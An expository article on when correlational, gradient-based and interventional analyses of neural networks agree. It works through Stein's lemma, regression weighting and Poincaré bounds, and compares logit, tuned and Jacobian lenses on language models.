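# When correlational, gradient-based and interventional analyses of neural networks agree

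## What do correlational, gradient-based and interventional analyses each measure?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps until the outputs are good, and nobody designs the resulting computation. Interpretability researchers try to work out what that computation is.

In a correlational analysis, researchers run the network on data, record what its parts do, and look for quantities that vary together. In a gradient-based analysis, they compute derivatives, which give the rate at which the output would change if some part changed a little. In an interventional analysis, they overwrite part of the computation while the network runs and measure how the output changes. Interventions give the most direct evidence about causes, but they require a lot of computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic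 Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that each intervention typically takes its own run of the network, which becomes impractical when there are many parts to test. One backward pass, the procedure that computes derivatives, covers all the parts at once. Researchers therefore use the analyses that need less computation in place of interventions, but this is useful only where they give the same answer as the intervention would.

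### Recording, differentiating and overwriting

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) represents a network as a chain of functions. The first function takes the input x and produces a₁ = f₁(x), the second takes a₁ and produces a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on until the last function produces the output y. The intermediate values are called activations. Each is the number, or vector of numbers, that a part of the network produces on a given input. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the activation discussed most often is the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

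We can write a network's output as y = g(a), where a is the activation at some middle layer and g is the function computed by the layers after it. The distribution of a describes which activations occur, and how often, when the network runs on a body of data. The function g is defined for every possible a, including activations that no input would produce. A correlation between a and y depends on both g and the distribution of a. A derivative or an intervention depends only on g and the activations at which someone chooses to evaluate it.

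The basic correlational quantity is the covariance of two numbers u and v over a data set, mean(uv) − mean(u)·mean(v). It is positive when u tends to be high where v is high. Dividing it by the standard deviations of u and v gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, trained to read some property of the input from an activation a. A linear probe predicts w·a + b, where w and b are learned in training. If such a probe can tell happy reviews from unhappy ones at layer 12, then some linear boundary at that layer separates the two. This doesn't show whether later layers use that boundary, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses.

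We use M for a single number that measures the output, such as how much higher a language model scores one next word than another. The gradient ∇M(a) at one input is the vector of derivatives of M with respect to each coordinate of a. When there are several output numbers yᵢ, their derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, with ∂yᵢ/∂aⱼ in row i and column j. Averaging the gradient or the Jacobian over the data gives an average derivative.

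An intervention sets an activation to a value it would not have had and runs the rest of the network from there. The literature on causality writes this as do(a = ã), where ã is the new value. Three kinds recur in interpretability:

- Ablation removes a part by setting its activation to zero or to its mean. The effect is M(0) − M(a), or the same with the mean in place of zero.
- Activation patching inserts the activation a′ that the network had on another input. The effect is M(a′) − M(a).
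- Steering adds a chosen vector v with some strength α. The effect is M(a + αv) − M(a).

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". Researchers copy an activation from the Italian prompt into the French one and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. This finds the parts responsible for the difference between the two prompts, but not those responsible for what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer should be a city. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses two terms from the causality literature to distinguish patching from steering. Patching is a "structural" intervention because it replaces the activation, which then no longer depends on the current input. Steering is a "parametric" one because it adds a term to the activation, which still varies with the input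 but from a shifted starting point.

### A copied unit

Correlational analysis can disagree with the other two even in a network small enough to work out by hand. One such network has an input x, two middle units h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and an output y = h₁. On the inputs x = 1, 2 and 3, h₂ and y both take the values 1, 2 and 3, so their covariance is 2/3 and their correlation is 1. The derivative of y with respect to h₂ is zero, because h₂ does not appear in the formula for y. Patching agrees with the derivative. If we run the network on x = 1 but replace h₂ with 3, its value on x = 3, y stays at 1. The same patch on h₁ changes y from 1 to 3.

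| Analysis | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with y | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative of y | 1 | 0 |
| Change in y at x = 1 after setting the unit to zero | −1 | 0 |
| Change in y at x = 1 after patching from x = 3 | +2 | 0 |
| Change in y after steering the unit by +5 | +5 | 0 |

No statistic computed from the recordings can show how y depends on h₁ and h₂, because the recordings of the two units are identical. A network with y = h₂ or y = ½h₁ + ½h₂ would have produced the same recordings. A linear probe that predicts y from both units fits perfectly with any two weights that add up to 1, and the usual small penalty on large weights makes them equal, at about ½ each.

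More data of the same sort does not help either. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves this for causal models that fit the data and differ only on combinations of values that the data never contain. If some permitted intervention separates the models, any method that only observes has a worst-case error that stays above a fixed positive level however large the data set grows. The researchers also trained ordinary convolutional networks on 60,000 images of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels in 26% of cases, the same rate at which labels based purely on hue differ from them.

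### Ducks and shadows

A milder version of the exact-copy problem occurs wherever two computations start from the same input. *Selection Theorems*, a post series by a 2022 AI Safety Camp team mentored by John Wentworth, describes the problem while looking for a way to measure modularity, the degree to which a network splits into parts that work mostly independently. The series treats modularity as a matter of how much information the parts pass to one another. Its example is a network that counts the ducks and the shadows in an image. Suppose that the network computes the two counts entirely separately, and that ducks cast many of the shadows in the training images. The two computations are then correlated, although neither sends information to the other.

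The natural yardstick for shared information is mutual information. For two units B and C it is

I(B;C) = Σ P(b,c) log₂( P(b,c) / (P(b)P(c)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values b and c. It is zero when B and C are independent, and otherwise counts the bits that knowing one reveals about the other. For the two tracks it is high, and for a reason that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, had already set out: a common cause produces mutual information between two variables even when no arrow runs from one to the other. Here the common cause is the image.

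In a network without randomness, subtracting the information that B and C both share with the input A from their mutual information, I(B;C), always leaves zero, so it can't correct for the influence of A. The information common to all three is I(B;C) − I(B;C|A), where I(B;C|A) is the information B and C still share once A is known. Because A fully determines B and C, I(B;C|A) is zero and the common information equals I(B;C).

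The corrected measure is rightly zero for the ducks, but it can also be zero when one component does depend on another. Suppose the input is the integer 345,789, B divides it by three to get 115,263, and C adds B's result to the input to get 461,052. C depends on B's result, yet the corrected measure is again zero. Janzing and colleagues describe the same failure for conditional information. If one cause of Y is a perfect copy of another, conditioning on the original hides the copy's influence, however strong it is.

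Determinism also limits what mutual information can measure. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, studied the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. In a deterministic network with strictly increasing nonlinearities, it is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input is discrete, it is the same constant for all but a negligible set of weights. Earlier studies had reported that this quantity changes during training, but they had sorted activations into bins before computing it. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the binned estimate tracks how tightly the activations cluster.

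So the modularity team turned to interventions. First run the network over the training data and record how often B takes each value. Then run it again with B overwritten by values drawn from that same distribution, without regard to the current input, and see how C responds. The proposed measure is

Σ P(b) P(c | do(B = b)) log₂( P(c | do(B = b)) / P(c) ).

Overwriting the duck count does not change the distribution of the shadow count, so every logarithm is log₂ 1 = 0 and the measure is zero. In the arithmetic example, overwriting B changes C, so the measure is positive. The team based the formula on intuition, without a proof, and was least sure which distribution the inserted values should follow.

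If P(c) is the distribution of C on ordinary runs, the formula fails on the arithmetic example, because overwriting B yields sums that no ordinary run produces. P(c) is zero for those sums, so the measure becomes infinite. Taking P(c) over the intervened runs fixes this and makes the expression a true mutual information. This version predates the team's proposal. Janzing and colleagues discuss it as one of several existing definitions of "information flow" and give a counterexample in which X and Z are independent fair coins and Y is 1 when they differ. Setting X to either value leaves Y a fair coin, so the flow from X to Y is zero, even though flipping X always flips Y. The measure misses this effect because it averages over Z before comparing the settings of X. Their own measure is how far the joint distribution of all the variables moves when the connection from X to Y is cut and Y receives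 an independent copy of X instead, which is one bit for the coins.

There seems to be no single right way to choose the inserted values. *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020) injects white noise into a layer, with every level of activation equally likely, and measures the information that reaches the next layer. This covers everything the connection could transmit. Drawing the values from the data instead covers what the connection transmits in practice, though it can still pair a value of B with an input that would never produce that value.

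### Four ways to agree

Two analyses can agree in at least four senses, and people often quote a result about one sense as if it were about another.

The strictest form of agreement is giving the same number. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares the true effect of a patch, M(a + δ) − M(a), with the estimate ∇M(a)·δ, where a is the activation and δ is the change in it. In the copied-unit network, the two are equal for both units. To include a covariance in this comparison, we must first divide it by the unit's variance, which gives a slope. The slope is 1 for both units, which matches the derivative for h₁ but not for h₂, where the derivative is 0.

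If a researcher only wants a shortlist of parts to test, the two analyses only need to rank the parts in the same order. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares patching with its gradient estimate in models that control robots from images and instructions, and reports two correlations between their scores. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it can be perfect even if one set is double the other. The Spearman correlation compares only their ranks. For the model π0.5, the Pearson correlation was 0.089 and the Spearman correlation was 0.097. Neither was distinguishable from zero, so the gradient estimate was no use for that model, even for making a shortlist.

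Vectors can be compared by direction, where a direction is a unit vector in the space of a layer's activations. The probe with equal weights on h₁ and h₂ points along the diagonal, 45 degrees from the gradient of y, which points along h₁ alone. Steering along the diagonal would still change y because the diagonal has a component along h₁. A probe's direction can therefore pass a steering test even when half of its weight is on a unit that has no effect on the output.

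Most papers are concerned with the loosest sense of agreement, in which the analyses lead to the same conclusion about whether the network uses a part at all. For h₂, the correlation suggests that the network uses it, while the derivative and every intervention indicate that it does not. Joshi and colleagues had language models, with some human checking, grade 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. In a typical case, a probing result was reported in words that imply the network relies on what the probe found. The figure is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes".

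### Two gaps

Where gradients belong in all this is a matter of some disagreement. Joshi and colleagues class gradient-based attribution as associational evidence, alongside probes, on the ground that nobody intervenes on anything. Sharkey and colleagues treat attribution as an attempt to measure causal importance, with the caveat that many gradient methods capture only a first-order approximation. For activations inside a network the second view seems the better one. By definition, the gradient's component along v is

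∇M(a)·v = limit, as ε goes to 0, of (M(a + εv) − M(a)) / ε.

The numerator is the effect of steering along v with strength ε. A gradient describes an infinitesimal intervention, which is why it could distinguish h₁ from h₂ when no recording could. Joshi and colleagues rightly warn that it applies only to one input and a vanishingly small change.

Correlational and interventional analyses can therefore differ for two reasons. First, correlations can differ from derivatives. Stein's lemma, a result about Gaussian variables, gives a condition under which the two can be related. Second, derivatives can differ from the effects of finite-size interventions. This second difference causes the errors in attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect as ∇M(a)·δ.

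A gradient-based analysis can agree with an interventional one but not a correlational one, or the other way round. The copied-unit network is an example of the first case. It is linear, so its derivatives give the exact effect of every intervention, but its correlations differ from its derivatives. For the second case, take a unit h that is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, with output y = h². The covariance of h and y is zero, and so is the average derivative. Yet on an input where h = 0, patching in the value 1 from another input raises y from 0 to 1.

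## When does a correlation equal an average derivative?

Correlations and derivatives agree if the rest of the network is linear. Let x be an activation with n coordinates, and let f(x) be the output number that the later layers compute from it. Let S be the covariance matrix of x, an n × n table with Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. If f(x) = g·x + c, the gradient is the same vector g at every input, and

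Cov(x, f(x)) = S g,

where the left side lists the covariance of each coordinate with the output. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of S gives S⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)) = g. The left side is now the weight vector of the least-squares linear fit, so an ordinary regression of the output on the activation recovers the gradient. The distribution of x doesn't matter, as long as S has an inverse. In the copied-unit network it has none, because every entry of S is 2/3.

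If f is curved, its gradient varies from input to input, but a regression gives a single vector. At best, that vector equals the gradient averaged over the data, E[∇f(x)].

### Stein's lemma

For Gaussian x, it does. Stein's lemma, which the statistician Charles Stein introduced in the 1970s while studying how to estimate the mean of a Gaussian, is the equation

E[∇f(x)] = S⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)).

In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Let x have mean μ, variance σ² and density p. The Gaussian density satisfies p′(x) = −(x − μ)p(x)/σ², and therefore (x − μ)p(x) = −σ²p′(x). Substituting this into the definition of the covariance gives

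Cov(x, f(x)) = ∫ f(x)(x − μ)p(x) dx = −σ² ∫ f(x)p′(x) dx = σ² ∫ f′(x)p(x) dx = σ² E[f′(x)].

The third step is integration by parts. It leaves a boundary term, f(x)p(x) at plus and minus infinity, which is zero unless f grows extremely fast. Dividing by σ² gives the lemma.

The function can have kinks, as ReLU does, but not jumps. A hard threshold that outputs 1 for positive x and 0 otherwise has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so its average derivative is zero, but its covariance with a standard Gaussian x is about 0.4.

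Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove the version for vectors in a way that also shows what happens when x is not Gaussian. They use the score, s(x) = ∇log p(x), which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The same integration by parts gives

E[∇f(x)] = −E[f(x) s(x)]

for any smooth density, again if the boundary terms vanish. Since the score averages to zero, the right side is a covariance. The average gradient is therefore always the covariance of the output with something, but that something is −s(x) and not x. For a Gaussian, −s(x) = S⁻¹(x − μ), which is why the ordinary covariance is enough.

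For other distributions, write s(x) = −S⁻¹(x − μ) + r(x), where r(x) measures how far the density departs from a Gaussian at x. The error of the regression is then

S⁻¹ Cov(x, f(x)) − E[∇f(x)] = E[(f(x) − E[f(x)]) r(x)].

Yan and colleagues bound the size of this error by the standard deviation of f(x) times the root mean square length of r(x). Applying the score identity to f(x) = x shows that r(x) is uncorrelated with every coordinate of x, so subtracting the best linear fit from f(x) leaves the error unchanged. We can therefore tighten the bound by replacing the standard deviation of f(x) with that of f(x) minus its best linear fit. A disagreement requires both a nonlinear function and a non-Gaussian activation, but in a space with thousands of coordinates r(x) can be long enough that a little nonlinearity matters.

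Economists use the score identity in reverse to estimate the average derivative for a non-Gaussian variable. *Optimally weighted average derivative effects* traces the integration by parts to work by Powell and colleagues in 1989, and *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (2024) uses a similar result to build estimators for any weighted average of slopes chosen in advance. Economists have no access to the function, so they must estimate how the density changes with the variable, whereas interpretability researchers can compute the derivative with a backward pass.

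### Which slopes a regression counts

For a single coordinate there is a more concrete account of what a regression measures when x is not Gaussian. We can treat f as a stack of small steps: as x passes the value t, the output rises by f′(t)dt. The covariance of x with a step at t is E[(x − μ)·1(x > t)], where 1(x > t) is 1 if x exceeds t and 0 otherwise. Adding up the steps gives

The slope from a linear regression of f(x) on x is a weighted average of the derivative f′. Specifically, Cov(x, f(x)) / Var(x) = ∫ f′(t) w(t) dt, where w(t) = E[x − μ | x > t] · P(x > t) / Var(x) and μ is the mean of x.

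*On Using Linear Regressions in Welfare Economics* (Yitzhaki, 1996) showed that a regression slope is a weighted average of this kind, and *Revised Yitzhaki* (Heckman and Pinto, 2022) gives the formula for the covariance. The weights are never negative and integrate to one. They are highest at the mean of x and fall to zero at the ends of its range (Kunievsky, 2025, *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*).

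For a Gaussian, w(t) equals the density p(t), which gives Stein's lemma again. No other distribution has this property, because setting w = p and differentiating gives σ²p′(t) = −(t − μ)p(t), the equation at the start of the proof, which only the Gaussian density solves.

Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1. Its density is 1/2 throughout, while the regression weights are ¾(1 − t²), so the regression gives the middle extra weight and the edges almost no weight. The function x³ is steepest at the edges, so its regression slope is only 0.6, while its average derivative is 1. A distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian has the opposite effect. If x has the density ½e^(−|x|), the average derivative of x³ is 6 and the regression slope is 12.

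Yitzhaki was worried about the second kind of case. When economists regress spending on income, the slopes of high-income groups largely determine the coefficient, which is a problem if the regression is meant to show how a policy affects welfare. A network unit that is usually silent but occasionally very active has a similarly skewed distribution.

An extreme example is a unit that is 0 on 99% of inputs and 10 on the remaining 1%. The weights are then 1/10 everywhere between 0 and 10, although the unit never takes a value in between, and the regression slope is (f(10) − f(0))/10. Let f(x) = max(0, x − 5), so that the unit affects the output only above 5. The function is flat at 0 and has slope 1 at 10, so its average derivative is 0.01, while the regression slope is 0.5. Patching the value 10 into an input where the unit was 0 raises the output by 5, which is 10 times the regression slope.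 The correlational analysis therefore predicts the effect of the intervention, while a prediction from the average derivative is 50 times too small. The correlational prediction is correct because nothing else that affects the output varies with the unit.

### Patterns and filters

Researchers often skip the multiplication by S⁻¹ and interpret the covariances themselves. For Gaussian x these are

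Cov(x, f(x)) = S E[∇f(x)],

which is the average gradient after S has stretched it towards the directions in which x varies most. The two vectors are parallel only if the average gradient is an eigenvector of S, for example if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is a list of weights for extracting a signal from many measurement channels, such as the electrodes on a scalp. A pattern lists how strongly the signal shows up in each channel. If the filter w extracts the single signal ŝ = w·x, the pattern is proportional to S w, which is Cov(x, ŝ). If the filter w consists of the weights from a least-squares regression on a target y, then S w also equals Cov(x, y), so the pattern is proportional to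 the raw covariances between the channels and the target.

Their simplest example has two channels. Channel x₁ records a signal of interest s plus a distraction d, such as a heartbeat, and channel x₂ records only d. The difference x₁ − x₂ recovers s perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1), which weights both channels equally strongly. But x₂ contains none of the signal, and the pattern is correctly zero there if s and d are independent.

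The weights are even more lopsided in another example, where two classes of Gaussian data have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between them. The noise in the two channels is correlated, and the optimal classifier uses the second channel to cancel noise in the first. The second channel therefore gets twice the weight of the first, although its correlation with the class label is just 0.04. Using both channels instead of the first alone raises the correlation with the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

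Haufe and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to interpret patterns. A surgeon who used filter weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue. The advice doesn't apply to a neural network whose output is the quantity under study. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are units, and the later layers compute y = x₁ − x₂. The filter (1, −1) is now the gradient of y. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output by d, but an analysis based on covariances would miss x₂ because it is uncorrelated with y.

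Changing an electrode's reading does not affect the brain, but when the entries of x are units in a network, changing one changes everything that later layers compute from it. A pattern is still the right tool for finding where in a network some information is visible, but the filter is better for predicting what happens when a researcher changes one coordinate and leaves the others alone.

Steering along the raw covariance, S ḡ, at least pushes the average output in the right direction. Here ḡ is the average gradient, and a small step along S ḡ changes the average output at the rate ḡᵀS ḡ, which is never negative because S is a covariance matrix. In the copied-unit network, for example, the diagonal passes a steering test even though it is 45 degrees from the gradient.

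### How smooth is smooth enough?

Stein's lemma concerns an average over inputs, which can be a poor description of every individual input. For f(x) = x² with standard Gaussian x, as for the unit with output h², the covariance and the average derivative are both zero, although the slope 2x is zero only at x = 0. The positive slopes at x > 0 cancel the negative slopes at x < 0.

Smoothness limits how much cancellation there can be, and for standard Gaussian x we can say precisely how much:

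|E[∇f(x)]|² ≤ Var(f(x)) ≤ E[|∇f(x)|²].

The second half is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) summarizes as saying that a function with a small gradient has a small variance. *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) states that the inequality holds in any number of dimensions without any extra constant, which matters for networks because a layer can have thousands of coordinates.

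Both halves follow from one calculation, shown here in one dimension. Write f as a sum c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … of Hermite polynomials. These begin with h₀ = 1, h₁ = x and h₂ = (x² − 1)/√2. Under a standard Gaussian they are uncorrelated, and all except the constant h₀ have variance 1. The derivative of hₖ is √k·hₖ₋₁, so

- E[f′(x)]² = c₁²
- Var(f(x)) = c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …
- E[f′(x)²] = c₁² + 2c₂² + 3c₃² + …

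The three numbers are equal only if every coefficient after c₁ is zero, which makes f a straight line. *Gauss and the identity function* (2020) gives this equality condition for the Poincaré inequality and credits the method behind it to Cacoullos (1982).

Sine waves show how quickly the three can separate. For f(x) = sin(wx) they are w²e^(−w²), (1 − e^(−2w²))/2 and w²(1 + e^(−2w²))/2.

| Function | Squared average slope | Variance | Average squared slope | Correlation with x |
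|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(0.5x) | 0.195 | 0.197 | 0.201 | 0.995 |
| sin(3x) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.047 |
| x² | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The slow wave is nearly straight over the range where most of the data lie, so all three numbers almost coincide. The fast wave goes up and down several times over the same range, and its slope ranges from −3 to 3 but averages only about 0.03. A researcher who looked at either the correlation or the average derivative would conclude that x hardly matters, although x completely determines the output.

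Dividing the first number by the second gives the squared correlation, which is the share of the variance that a linear fit explains. In terms of the Hermite coefficients, the variance the fit misses is c₂² + c₃² + …. This is at most half the variance of the slope f′(x), which is 2c₂² + 3c₃² + …. If the slope barely changes from one input to the next, a regression on x must explain nearly all of the output, and its coefficient must be close to the derivative at most inputs.

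Smoothness in this sense depends on the data as well as the function. If the standard deviation of x were 1/6 instead of 1, sin(3x) would behave exactly like the slow wave in the table. For correlations and gradients to agree, the slope must change little over the range that the activations cover, and a limit on how steep a network can be does not guarantee this.

The Poincaré inequality already has a practical use in global sensitivity analysis, where engineers study which uncertain inputs account for the variation in the output of a simulator. The total Sobol index of an input is the share of the output's variance that involves this input, alone or in combination with others. Estimating it can take a great many simulator runs. Sobol and Kucherenko linked such indices to derivatives in a 2009 paper. If the inputs are independent,

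total Sobol index of xᵢ ≤ Cᵢ · E[(∂f/∂xᵢ)²] / Var(f),

where Cᵢ depends only on the distribution of xᵢ and equals its variance if xᵢ is Gaussian. *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016) describes how engineers use the bound for cheap screening: an input with a small average squared derivative can't be responsible for much of the variance. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Linear Inverse Problems* (2023) does the same in a problem where estimating the indices directly could take too many evaluations.

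The bound can show that an input accounts for little of the output's variance, but not that it accounts for much. For sin(3x) the bound is 4.5/0.5 = 9, which is uninformative because a share of variance is never more than 1. The derivative must be squared before averaging, since the plain average derivative of x² would wrongly suggest that x has no effect. Applying the bound to the units of a network is also difficult because they are rarely independent of one another.

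### Variables that move together

So far the output has depended on x alone. In most networks there are other paths from the input to the output. A language model's prediction depends on the residual stream at many token positions, and an attention head adds its output to a stream that also carries information around it. Let z stand for whatever else the output depends on, so that y = f(x, z). If x and z are single numbers and jointly Gaussian, Stein's lemma gives

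Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = E[∂f/∂x] + (Cov(x, z)/Var(x)) · E[∂f/∂z].

The last term is the omitted-variable error. It is zero if z is uncorrelated with x or has an average effect of zero. Otherwise, the slope on x also reflects the effect of z. In the copied-unit network, this term accounts for the whole slope of 1 on the unused unit h₂. That case doesn't require a Gaussian assumption because the network is linear.

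Adding z to the regression does not solve this problem for exact copies, because S has no inverse. For near-copies, S has an inverse, but small errors in the estimated covariances can produce large errors in the weights.

For non-Gaussian variables, even a linear regression that includes z can give x the wrong coefficient. Kunievsky simulated a case in which z is uniform between 0 and 5, x is sin(z) plus Gaussian noise, and y is sin²(z) + z² plus noise. Here x has no effect on y, but regressing y on x and z gives x a coefficient of −0.512. A straight line in z can't fit the curve sin²(z) + z², and x helps predict the part that the line misses, so giving x a nonzero coefficient improves the fit. In another of his simulations, the true slope is 1 everywhere, and the regression gives 1.997.

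He also proves that this can't happen if the average of x at each value of z is a linear function of z. The coefficient on x is then a weighted average of the derivatives of y with respect to x, with no negative weights. Gaussian variables meet this condition, as do variables with other elliptical distributions. When the condition fails, a researcher can fix the regression by estimating the average of x at each value of z and adding it as another variable.

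In a network, a researcher can compute the gradients and measure each source of error separately. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, do this for sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They compare two predictions of what an intervention will do on average. One uses the slope of a linear probe. The other multiplies the gradient by the change in activation on each prompt and averages the results. They prove that

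probe's prediction − gradient's prediction = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The Stein residual is the error from using a regression slope in place of an average gradient. It is zero if the output is linear in the activations, or if the activations are Gaussian with an invertible covariance.

Suppose a probe reads the coordinate d·x along a direction d. When this coordinate rises by 1 in the data, the rest of the activation tends to change too, and the best linear estimate of the whole change is v = S d/(dᵀS d), which is a pattern in the sense of Haufe and colleagues. For Gaussian activations, the probe's slope is the average gradient along v, whereas steering moves the activation along d. The omitted-variable term is therefore the dot product of the average gradient with v − d, which is zero when v = d.

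The last term is zero for steering, which adds the same vector on every input, but it matters for ablation, where the change is larger on inputs where the unit is more active. For example, suppose the output is ½x² and x is a standard Gaussian. Setting x to zero changes x by −x, and the gradient is x. Both average to zero, so multiplying their averages predicts no effect. Averaging their product instead predicts an effect of −1. The true average effect is −½, because the gradient shrinks as x moves toward zero.

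Guo and colleagues measured these terms in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1, using tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. They started from directions that a statistical test on recorded activations had identified as important. For the typical direction, the steering effect estimated from the gradient was only about 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. Of the two remaining sources of error, the Stein residual had a median size of 58% to 92% of the probe's slope, depending on the model, and the omitted-variable term had a median size of 41% to 59%. If the activations had been Gaussian, the Stein residual would have been zero, but the omitted-variable term would have remained.

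These percentages come from groups of at most eleven prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. A handful of points is never exactly Gaussian, even when drawn from a Gaussian distribution, so part of the Stein residual could come from the small group sizes rather than the shape of the underlying activation distribution. Guo and colleagues checked for sampling noise and reached the same qualitative conclusion. They also tried probes that averaged over token positions. These captured most of what the original probe missed at positions it didn't read, but they still overstated the effect overall.

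The same two problems affect the template lens, a readout that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) justify with Stein's lemma in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They acknowledge that the activations are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than the activation they read.

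## Do regression-based and Jacobian-based readouts of a language model agree?

If the conditions of Stein's lemma held inside a language model, linear regression and averaging Jacobians would produce the same matrix. For the regression, we fit the best linear map from the residual stream at a middle layer to the residual stream at the last layer. For the average Jacobian, we compute the Jacobian of the last layer with respect to the middle one and average it over the data. Researchers have built both kinds of map for large models, since either can translate a middle-layer activation into words. They call such a readout a lens.

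### Three maps to the last layer

At the end of a language model, a normalisation step rescales the residual stream, and a matrix W_U, the unembedding, turns the result into a score for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. A lens applies the same steps to an activation h from an earlier layer, after multiplying it by a matrix A and adding a constant vector b:

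lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(A h + b)).

In the logit lens, A is the identity matrix and b is zero. It shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020 and found that it worked on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reported that it is less reliable on other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the last token the model had read.

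Their remedy was the tuned lens. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained A and b on about 65 million tokens of text to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. This is a regression, although it fits the output probabilities and not the final residual stream. The tuned lens predicted the model's output much better than the logit lens did. Ablating the directions that mattered most to the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output, so a regression can find directions that the network uses.

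The Jacobian lens sets b to zero and uses the average Jacobian for A:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The average includes later positions t′ because attention can carry information forward from t. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues estimated J_ℓ from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. For each sequence, they ran the model, summed one coordinate of the final residual stream over all positions, and ran a backward pass to get the derivatives of that sum with respect to the stream at every layer and position. Averaging these derivatives over positions gives one row of each layer's matrix, so each sequence requires one backward pass per coordinate of the stream.

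The formula has an average over t′ where the procedure has a sum. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which adapts the lens to the Mamba family of models, also writes this step as a sum. With 128 positions, the sum is 64.5 times the average over all pairs of positions, but the difference is harmless because the normalisation step removes this factor.

Each lens assigns every vocabulary word a vector in activation space. For a word whose row in W_U is u, the logit lens uses u and the Jacobian lens uses J_ℓᵀu, which is the average gradient of the word's score if we ignore the final normalisation.

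### Mars before red

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5, to see which best reveals a concept that the model must work out to reach its answer but that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For one prompt, the model must work out "Mars" to reach the answer "red". Across the layers where the Jacobian lens gave sensible readings, its top word was first "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it gave only meaningless fragments below layer 58, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" further down its list in some layers.

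The full comparison used six types of prompt: questions that need several facts, prompts in other languages, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. Each lens was scored on how high it ranked the concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six types, but it only modestly outscored the logit lens on multi-fact questions and evocative passages. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on evocative passages and couplets. For those two types, the researchers took the reading at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the concept, and the tuned lens is trained only to predict that token.

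The researchers then tested the word vectors by intervening on them. On multi-fact questions, ablating the unspoken concept along its Jacobian-lens vector changed the output probabilities about twice as much as ablating it along the logit-lens or tuned-lens vector. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. They also swapped concepts by exchanging the activation's coordinates along the vectors for two words, such as "Mars" and "Venus", and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model relies on these coordinates, its answer should change to match the new concept. Swaps along Jacobian-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than the alternatives in all three model sizes tested.

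The ranking reverses for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens predicts it best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicts it worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this desirable, because their lens is meant to show intermediate steps. That is a reasonable view of a tool for reading concepts, but the result also means that the regression and the average Jacobian are far from interchangeable.

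### Agreement by depth

How much the three lenses agree depends on the layer. In the first third of the network, any two lenses agree on the top word at most occasionally. In the last few layers, all three almost always agree on it, and their vectors for the same word point in almost the same direction.

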